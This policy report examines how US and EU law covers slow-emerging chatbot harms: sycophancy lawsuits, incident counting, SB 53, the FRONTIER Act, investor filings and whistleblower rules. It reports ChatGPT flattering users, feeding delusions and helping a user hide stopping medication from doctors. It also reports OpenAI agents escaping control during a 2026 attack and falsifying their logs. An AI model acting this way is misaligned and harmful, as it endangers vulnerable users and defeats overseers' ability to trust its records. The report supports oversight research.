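| 100,000 | One year | 27 | 54 |

Only the last trial could reliably distinguish a doubled risk from chance. OpenAI has enough users to run one, and it already gives different versions of ChatGPT to different groups before a release. In April 2025, it used these tests to check whether people liked the new version and came back. It could instead give a random group a less agreeable version for a year and compare their signs of distress with those of users who keep the default. No one would get a more flattering model than the one they already use.

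Much of the evidence so far comes from individual cases. The *Times* reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. In some cases the delusion began in the conversation itself. ChatGPT told a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. Such cases make it plausible that a chatbot can feed a delusion, but they don't show how many of these people would have fallen ill anyway.

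Researchers have better evidence that newer models respond more safely. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o. But Nina Vasan, who directs the Stanford lab, said GPT-5 could not detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation, where slow harm would appear.

### What the lawsuits have revealed

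Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide on 11 April. ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis hotline but also discouraged him from telling his family. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update it later withdrew, so the update cannot have contributed to his death. His parents sued OpenAI that August.

His parents learned what had happened from his chats. In their complaint, they also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If that is right, the company had a warning that his family could not see. They allege that these alerts led to no intervention.

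OpenAI denies responsibility. In a court filing quoted by Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, it blamed Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. It also argued that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk before he used it. A study with a comparison group could test whether ChatGPT adds to existing risk, but it couldn't settle whether it did so for one person. Krueger's tests in 2020 make "unforeseeable" harder to defend. OpenAI has also acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations.

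Later lawsuits describe slower changes. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say he had used ChatGPT for nearly three years without trouble. In January 2026 he asked it whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, they allege, its answers led him from Marcus Aurelius to nihilism and then presented suicide in a harmful way. On 30 March he asked directly about ending his life, and he died on 22 April, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app in February, so if the family's account is accurate, replacing that model did not solve the problem. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that two other plaintiffs allege several months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis.

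In another case, Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her medication and encouraged her to hide it from her doctors. Without a record of the chats, her family might never have suspected ChatGPT. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued.

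On 14 October 2026, eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI. They mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). New Mexico took the same approach in its first case against Meta. The eight states also argue that sycophancy was a way to keep people using the product.

Much of the public evidence about OpenAI's motives comes from employees rather than court-ordered documents. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the *Times*. An attached memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. Both could be true, and a count of returning users doesn't show which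 of them find ChatGPT useful and which have become dependent on it.

### Why incident databases miss gradual harm

Several public databases collect reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) examines 499 incidents from two of them, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it must be sudden. Six months of growing isolation would therefore count only if they ended in an event that a journalist reported, such as a suicide.

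Li and colleagues found that most recorded incidents harmed people who had not been using the AI system, such as the subjects of fake pornographic images. But they acknowledge that gradual harms, including psychological addiction and isolation, may fall mainly on users and rarely reach incident databases. Users may therefore bear a larger share of the harm than the count suggests.

Incident counts can also mislead by making the product of a company that publishes honest figures look far more dangerous than a competitor's. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It counted two instances of harm in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two entries, one of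 which was about OpenAI's own estimate of how many users had suicidal thoughts. Only six of the 2025 entries described individual people.

### Counting incidents against use

Two proposals from 2026 borrow from public health to make these counts more useful. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a count mixes three things, which a simple formula separates:

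reported incidents = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms that people report

Reports of harm can increase because more people use chatbots or because a famous lawsuit prompts families to look at old conversations, much as people reported old heart attacks after Vioxx was withdrawn. Dividing the number of reports by the number of users corrects for growth, but researchers still have to account for changes in how likely people are to report harm.

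In a made-up example, a chatbot triples its users in a year, and researchers somehow know about every mental health crisis it causes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Crises | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| Crises per million users | 10 | 6 |
| Heavy users | 1 million | 2 million |
| Crises among heavy users | 200 | 800 |
| Crises per million heavy users | 200 | 400 |

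Crises rise by 80% while the rate per user falls by 40%, even though the risk for heavy users has doubled. A newspaper that reported only the total would make the chatbot seem more dangerous, and a company that reported only the rate would make it seem safer. The heaviest users fared worst in the MIT study, so the average rate could hide the harm that researchers are looking for.

Mengesha and colleagues apply the idea to American users' conversations about suicide and self-harm. They estimate that these conversations rose from 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. By these estimates, the share of bad responses fell from 60% to about 33%. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the chance that use grew while the rate of bad responses fell at only 59%.

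Those percentages are uncertain. The share of bad responses comes from OpenAI's tests on especially difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in these tests don't represent ordinary use. The estimate also applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, because Google, for example, had published no comparable data for Gemini as of May 2026. And it assumes that 0.15% of users had such conversations every week throughout both years. If chatbots were slowly making more people suicidal, that share would rise, but the estimate would not reflect the increase.

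The method works better where the law requires the data. California makes companies that test self-driving cars report both their collisions and the miles they drive, and Abraham and colleagues used these records to check an incident database. Even for car accidents, reports lagged behind events by 170 days on average. The researchers concluded that statistical models could not classify the risk on their own, and recommended that panels of experts interpret the results.

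### Would California's chatbot law reveal a slow rise?

In October 2025, California passed SB 243, the first major disclosure law for this kind of harm. It covers "companion chatbots", which give human-like responses and can meet a person's social needs over repeated conversations. It exempts some narrower products, such as bots used only for customer service. ChatGPT seems to fit the definition, though a company could dispute the line between a general assistant and a companion.

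Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing their chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know that a user is a child, they must remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. Each report must state how many times the operator referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year and describe its procedures for dealing with suicidal thoughts.

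Periodic disclosure suits harm that emerges slowly, but the number of referrals is a poor measure of that harm. If referrals rise from one million to two million, the company may have twice as many users, its detection may have improved, or more users may be in danger. A company whose chatbot rarely detects distress will report few referrals. The law does not require operators to report how many users they have, so nobody can calculate a rate from the reports alone. It also does not require them to report on psychosis or emotional dependence.

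The law requires operators to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, and users injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. These provisions may lead to better safeguards, but they are unlikely to reveal a slow rise in harm unless the state also collects the number of users, broken down by age and hours of use. When an operator changes its detection method, it should run the old and new methods on the same sample for a while so that readers can tell a change in users from a change in measurement.

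### Access to conversations

Outside researchers could check the companies' figures if they had access to the conversations, but that access could compromise users' privacy. People tell ChatGPT about affairs, illnesses and abuse, and removing a name does not always hide who is writing. If users expect strangers to read their chats, some of those in most danger may stop confiding at all.

Courts have not treated this objection as decisive. In a copyright case brought by the *New York Times* and others, OpenAI resisted handing over 20 million conversations, partly on privacy grounds, but a federal judge ordered it to produce them with identifying details removed. Lawyers in that case may therefore see more ChatGPT conversations than any psychiatrist has seen in a study of psychosis.

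Chatbot companies could search their own data and give researchers only the totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. Researchers then wouldn't always need to read the chats, but someone would still have to check the accuracy of the searches against real conversations, perhaps from users who had agreed to share them.

Even then, the totals would be counts of worrying messages rather than illnesses. To learn how many users became ill, researchers would have to link chats to medical records with each person's consent. People experiencing a delusion may be among the least likely to consent, particularly if a chatbot has been agreeing with them for months.

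## What AI laws require developers to disclose

California's chatbot law will produce a yearly figure on users in distress, but the laws written for frontier developers concentrate on sudden catastrophes. The first of these in the United States was California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). SB 53 applies to any company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large frontier developers" and have extra duties.

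In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than SB 53, and then asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. SB 53 is meant to write those recommendations into law, as the Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* explains.

### Catastrophic risk and the single-incident rule

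Most of SB 53 depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

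- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "single incident" exclude most harm that builds up. Suppose a chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over two years. The total is above the threshold of 50, but each death on its own is far below it. Because the law doesn't define "incident", a lawyer could argue that one faulty update led to all the deaths and that the update was the incident. The lawyer would then have to show that flattering a suicidal person counts as one of the three kinds of conduct, which looks difficult.

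The rule is also hard to apply to some conduct that is plainly on the list. An AI agent that steals $20 from each of 60 million bank accounts over a year takes $1.2 billion. The risk of these thefts is catastrophic if a court treats them as one incident, but not if it treats them as 60 million.

Slow harm can still qualify if it starts with a single incident. For example, a virus that someone engineers with a model's help and releases once might kill people for months. But PFOA in drinking water and a gradual decline in teenagers' mental health, from the earlier cases, would not qualify because neither involved a single incident.

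The thresholds are also high. No incident that AI companies have disclosed has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

### Which incidents developers must report

California law requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how narrow these categories are.

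| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Did the Hugging Face attack qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), resulting in death or injury | No, there were no known injuries |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about | No, the damage was nowhere near the thresholds |
| Loss of control of a model, causing death or injury | No, OpenAI lost control but there were no known injuries |
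| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this | Arguable |

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, calls this a mistake. One could argue that the fourth row does cover it, because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified their logs and the test they were taking measured hacking rather than deception. OpenAI could reply that the tampering did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer makes that judgement first, much as DuPont decided for itself whether its rat studies showed a "substantial" risk.

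Even a wider definition of an incident would not have revealed the 2026 intrusions much sooner, because the 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident. Anthropic found its April intrusions on 24 July, so a report would have been due on 8 August, nine days after the company told the public. No deadline applies to incidents that a developer fails to discover because it never reads its records.

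The deadline might have helped with the Medicare website. OpenAI had recorded that intrusion by 12 August, so a report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before the company emailed Australia. But the report would have gone to an emergency office in California. SB 53 lets the state pass reports to the federal government and its own agencies, but does not require anyone to tell the victim.

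In August OpenAI asked California to widen the law. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, also links the request to the Hugging Face attack. This would be a bigger change than a shorter deadline, because it would require developers to look for such conduct. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, has since adopted real-time monitoring of its own training, so the new duty would be less of a burden for it than for a competitor without such monitoring.

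### Frameworks and risk summaries

The other duties in SB 53 apply before anything has gone wrong, which makes them better suited to latent hazards. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. It must also cover risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

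When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and how much outsiders were involved in them. It can do this in a system card, the technical document that companies already publish with most new models.

The third set of documents, which the public cannot see, consists of summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a large developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send these to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another "reasonable" schedule it chooses. They cover the period before release, when outsiders know least, and the incidents of 2026 happened in training and testing. But because the duty is to summarise "any assessment", a company that has done none has nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, since it must describe how the company assesses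 internal risks and the company must then do what it describes.

SB 53 lets each company decide what to promise, so a company can be penalised for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that the wording was ambiguous.

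The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made them in good faith and had reasonable grounds. This prohibition resembles the securities rules Frances Haugen used against Facebook, but it applies even if the people misled aren't investors.

### Penalties and enforcement so far

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under the law if it doesn't.

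Nobody outside the government yet knows how well incident reporting is working. Incident reports and internal-risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed and the figures combined. If only two or three companies file reports, the office may have to leave out a lot to keep them anonymous.

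No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws instead.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law has no systematic way to check whether companies comply. The advocacy group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Newsom, who signed the bill, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

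### How other laws compare

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the choices California makes in carrying out SB 53 will affect AI policy elsewhere. Other legislatures have copied its text. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and its penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Of the California, New York and Illinois laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires third-party audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) calls SB 315 the first such law in the country.

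Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill, which Congress is considering, grew out of a broader draft that Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws.

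| Law | Duty | Type | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Event-triggered | Fast-surfacing harm, and one latent hazard (a deceptive model) |
| California SB 53 | Review the published framework yearly and send internal-risk summaries about every three months | Periodic | Latent hazards |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Event-triggered | Mainly fast-surfacing harm |
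| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Publish a safety framework and keep it up to date | Periodic | Latent hazards |
| Illinois SB 315 | Hire outside auditors, from 2028 | Audit | Latent hazards |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Event-triggered | Fast-surfacing harm, and slow-emerging harm if someone attributes it |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Update risk reports on the most capable models at least every six months | Periodic | Latent hazards, and some slow-emerging harm |
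| EU AI Act and code of practice | Have outsiders evaluate models, with exceptions | Audit | Latent hazards |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Event-triggered | Fast-surfacing harm and latent hazards |
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Send internal-risk summaries about every three months | Periodic | Latent hazards |
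| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Undergo a yearly audit and, for the largest developers, an assessment at least every six months | Audit | Latent hazards |
| FRONTIER Act, November rework | Report a wider range of incidents | Event-triggered | Depends on the final definition |
| FRONTIER Act, November rework | Disclose and audit the use of AI to build new AI | Disclosure and audit | Latent hazards |

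The American laws and bills in the table do little about slow-emerging harm. Europe's rules go further because they have no minimum number of victims. Under the AI Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one person's death or serious harm to someone's health. The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show they comply, gives them ten days to report a death and includes harm to mental health among the harms to report. The death of one teenager could qualify if the developer accepts that its chatbot contributed. A small rise in depression across millions of users would still involve no particular incident to report.

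The code also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess, alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A developer that took this seriously might study how its chatbot affects people over months. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, but companies that don't sign must still obey the AI Act, though they can propose their own way of doing so. Fines for developers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or €300 million for a company with €10 billion in sales.

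### The FRONTIER Act

The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), copies SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. It makes a more useful change to the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers losing control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would very probably have qualified.

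The 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so it can't postpone the deadline by continuing to investigate. If the Medicare intrusion counted as a loss of control, the bill would have required OpenAI to report it by about 15 August, even though the company wanted more facts first.

Each day of a continuing violation also counts separately, at up to $1 million a day. Under this rule, OpenAI could have been fined up to about $26 million for staying silent from 15 August to 10 September. The EPA had a similar power over DuPont, but no judge imposed the full daily fine. The bill's reporting section, like SB 53, requires developers to tell officials but not victims.

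The bill adds two outside checks. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed its framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and competent assessors could easily disagree about that.

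Developers choose and pay these auditors, the same arrangement under which Arthur Andersen failed at Enron. The bill bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other and bans fees that depend on the audit's results. An auditor can also lose its licence if a model it assessed turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This gives auditors a reason to report problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

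Auditors would have much better access than METR and Redwood Research had when they reviewed the Hugging Face attack. The bill would require a developer to provide the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit, and would require a verifier to describe any material limit on what it could see. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the annual audit.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a further power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. Disclosures would then reach an official who could act on them, though the FAA had a similar power in 2018 and did not ground the 737 MAX.

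The main dispute has been over preemption, where federal law displaces state law. The original bill would stop states from imposing their own new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic AI risks, and the summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as its targets. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a floor vote in December.

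After the Democrats won the House in November, Trahan began rewriting the bill. Citing Politico, Lau and colleagues report that the new version would override only weaker state laws and make developers report more kinds of incident. Developers would also have to disclose any "recursive self-improvement", meaning the use of AI to create its own successors with little human involvement, and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. Audits would suit this hazard because a company can automate its research without releasing anything, so only the developer can see it happening.

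### What companies tell their investors

Publicly traded American companies already have a broader duty to regularly describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they can be held liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these descriptions include the harm that AI systems actually cause.

Researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and 18,229 securities filings by 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or security vulnerabilities. A person who checked 100 of the incidents largely agreed with the sorting. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports before and after the incident. The researchers checked whether the filings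 in force when each of these incidents began, and the next regular filing, warned of that type of risk.

| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Filings covered 67% of "system failures", in which an AI system makes mistakes, breaks down or has security flaws. They covered only 2% (4 of 169) of "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable news, and concentration of power. The companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%.

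A match means only that a filing mentioned the right type of risk. In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and the study counts the incident as covered because filings by Alphabet, Google's owner, already mentioned that type of risk. Nearly half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. The 50% coverage is therefore a generous estimate.

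One of the study's own checks makes the 67% less impressive. The researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year to estimate how many matches would occur by chance. Companies would have disclosed 54% of system failures beforehand by chance alone, compared with the actual 62%, so most of the coverage could come from companies that list many risks rather than from companies that foresee their own. For social system harms, the actual figure was 1%, which is too far below the 29% expected by chance to be an accident.

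These categories mix fast and slow harms. A crash caused by driver-assistance software is a system failure that is apparent immediately, while a chatbot's bad medical advice may take months to hurt anyone. Most social system harms build up gradually, but people can notice a fake video of a politician within hours. The category closest to the harm in the ChatGPT lawsuits is overreliance and unsafe use, one of a group of risk types for which filings missed between 55% and 64% of incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet, Meta and Snap mostly leave out the risks of their chatbots.

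Whether a harm can be attributed to a company explains the pattern better than how quickly the harm occurs. People can sue a company that violates their privacy, which gives investors a reason to care. If search results slowly drive independent newspapers out of business, few readers can show a specific loss. But the researchers could not observe what each incident cost a company, so they can't rule out that some companies omitted risks that mattered to investors.

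The share of incidents missing from filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies began to list more AI risks after ChatGPT appeared. The share for social system harms hardly changed, from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

The sample excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. The databases also rely on news reports, so the study can't show how companies treat harm in their filings when no journalist has noticed it.

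### Objections to disclosure rules

The filings support the common objection that mandatory disclosure produces vague text. In 845 incidents, the company disclosed the relevant type of risk both before and after the incident. In 88% of these, it left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the risk. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised. Cybersecurity warnings also became less informative. Companies that gave them used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, but the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011 and companies began giving warnings regardless of their exposure.

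Disclosure rules work better when they require facts rather than warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Operators couldn't meet that requirement with a general statement that accidents might happen. An AI law could likewise require developers to report how many times they lost control of an agent and how long they took to notice. SB 53 requires incident reports to include the date, a plain description and whether the model was in internal use, but the public will see only combined figures.

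A stronger objection is that disclosure can weaken security. A detailed report on how an agent escaped could help someone repeat the attack, and a description of a model's defences could help someone steal it. SB 53 addresses this by keeping reports confidential and letting companies redact what they publish. A company must describe what it removed and why, as far as security allows, and keep the full version for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also require companies to send the full version to the Commerce Department.

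A five-year retention period may be enough for a cyberattack but is short for a harm that emerges slowly. Lawyers reconstructed DuPont's decisions from decades-old documents. The bill's rule for audit reports is better, because companies must keep them for as long as a model is in use and for five years afterwards.

Companies also worry about cost, especially if 50 states write 50 different rules. The heaviest duties in these laws apply only to the largest developers, so the burden on small companies is a weak argument against them. If an annual audit cost $3 million, a developer at the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold would spend less than 1% of its AI budget on it. Conflicting rules are a more reasonable worry. SB 53 lets California accept incident reports filed under an equivalent or stricter federal rule instead of its own, so Congress could reduce the duplication without abolishing the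 state laws.

Over-reporting could make serious cases harder to find, and some of the reports prompted by the EPA's 1991 amnesty were probably trivial. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control", so a cautious lawyer might report every agent that opens the wrong file. But the FDA receives more than two million reports a year about medicines, while California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents just over 80 times, and an office with a few specialists could read that many reports.

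Regulators would learn more about distress among chatbot users from periodic totals than from separate reports, because no agency could investigate the conversations of more than a million people a week.

A duty to report bad findings can also discourage companies from looking for them, the problem that arose with Instagram. One response is to require monitoring, as OpenAI has proposed, and another is to give an auditor access to the logs.

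In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the experts Newsom appointed argued that governments need reports to learn from harm that occurs in practice, as they do in medicine and aviation, because tests before release cannot anticipate everything that happens once millions of people use a model. An agency can also use such reports to find where its rules are out of date. The experts recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users, who see harm that the company may miss. They accepted that such a system needs a clear definition of what to report and enough staff to read the reports.

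SB 53 lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, which may choose whether to review the report. But the law's definition of such an incident leaves users little to report. A mother who believes that three months of conversations with a chatbot made her son psychotic could fill in the form, but she would be asked to explain why this was a critical safety incident, and under the law's definition it almost certainly wasn't.

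## Rules that protect and reward AI whistleblowers

When a mother sees that her son is ill, only the chatbot company's employees can see whether thousands of other users show the same signs. Those employees can lose their jobs for speaking up, and at OpenAI they could once have lost pay they had already earned. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had earned as part of their pay.

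One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. After the press coverage, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop using such agreements, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and to tolerate public warnings if those routes failed. "Ordinary whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity," they wrote.

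Most frontier developers are based in California, where the general whistleblower law protects employees who report a violation of any law, but not those who report a danger that no law forbids. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose own tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff consider easy to evade, misrepresents the test results in public and releases the model anyway. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but an employee who wants to warn an agency beforehand can't be sure that the company is breaking the law, so they might lose their job for speaking up.

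Confidentiality agreements add to the uncertainty. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce them against whistleblowers, but an employee finds out only after being sued. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, lawyers for the OpenAI employees took a route similar to Frances Haugen's and complained to the SEC. They argued that the company's agreements broke the SEC's rule against silencing people who report securities violations.

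### Who can report what

California, the European Union and Congress have each tried to protect AI whistleblowers, and only the first two have passed laws.

| | California's SB 53 | EU Whistleblower Directive, applied to the AI Act | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (pending in Congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Any employee, for violations of law; only staff who handle critical safety risks, for lawful dangers | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and shareholders | Current and former employees and contractors |
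| What they can report | Violations, and specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Violations of federal law on AI, security flaws that could let outsiders steal AI technology, and failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague able to fix the problem | The company, an authority and, in some circumstances, the public | Congress, federal officials or a manager |
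| Remedy for retaliation | Damages and court orders | Compensation and interim relief under national law | Reinstatement and double back pay |

SB 53 gives the widest protection to reports that a company has broken SB 53 itself. Any employee can tell the authorities that a developer failed to report an incident, ignored its own safety framework or made misleading statements about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this gives a company a reason to tell employees when it has reported an incident, because employees can report the incident themselves if they reasonably believe the company hasn't.

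When an employee reports a danger that involves no violation of the law, SB 53 protects them only if they are a "covered employee", meaning someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition could include everyone who works on information security or only a few people on the safety team, and a court may have to decide. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, so the law's thresholds apply to whistleblowers too, and LawAI points out that an employee who expects 49 deaths seems to have no protection.

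An early draft of SB 53 covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees, but the final law omits contractors and advisers. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. SB 53 would not have protected the METR and Redwood researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices, because they worked for other organisations.

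The European rules cover more people but, like California's older law, depend on a breach. From August 2026, the AI Act extends the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report violations of the Act. Under the Directive, a breach can include conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally violating it. The Directive also protects colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation over a report. It protects people who go public if the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act in time, whereas neither SB 53 nor the federal bill clearly protects someone who talks to a journalist. But an OpenAI engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on American law, so the Directive mainly helps people who work in Europe.

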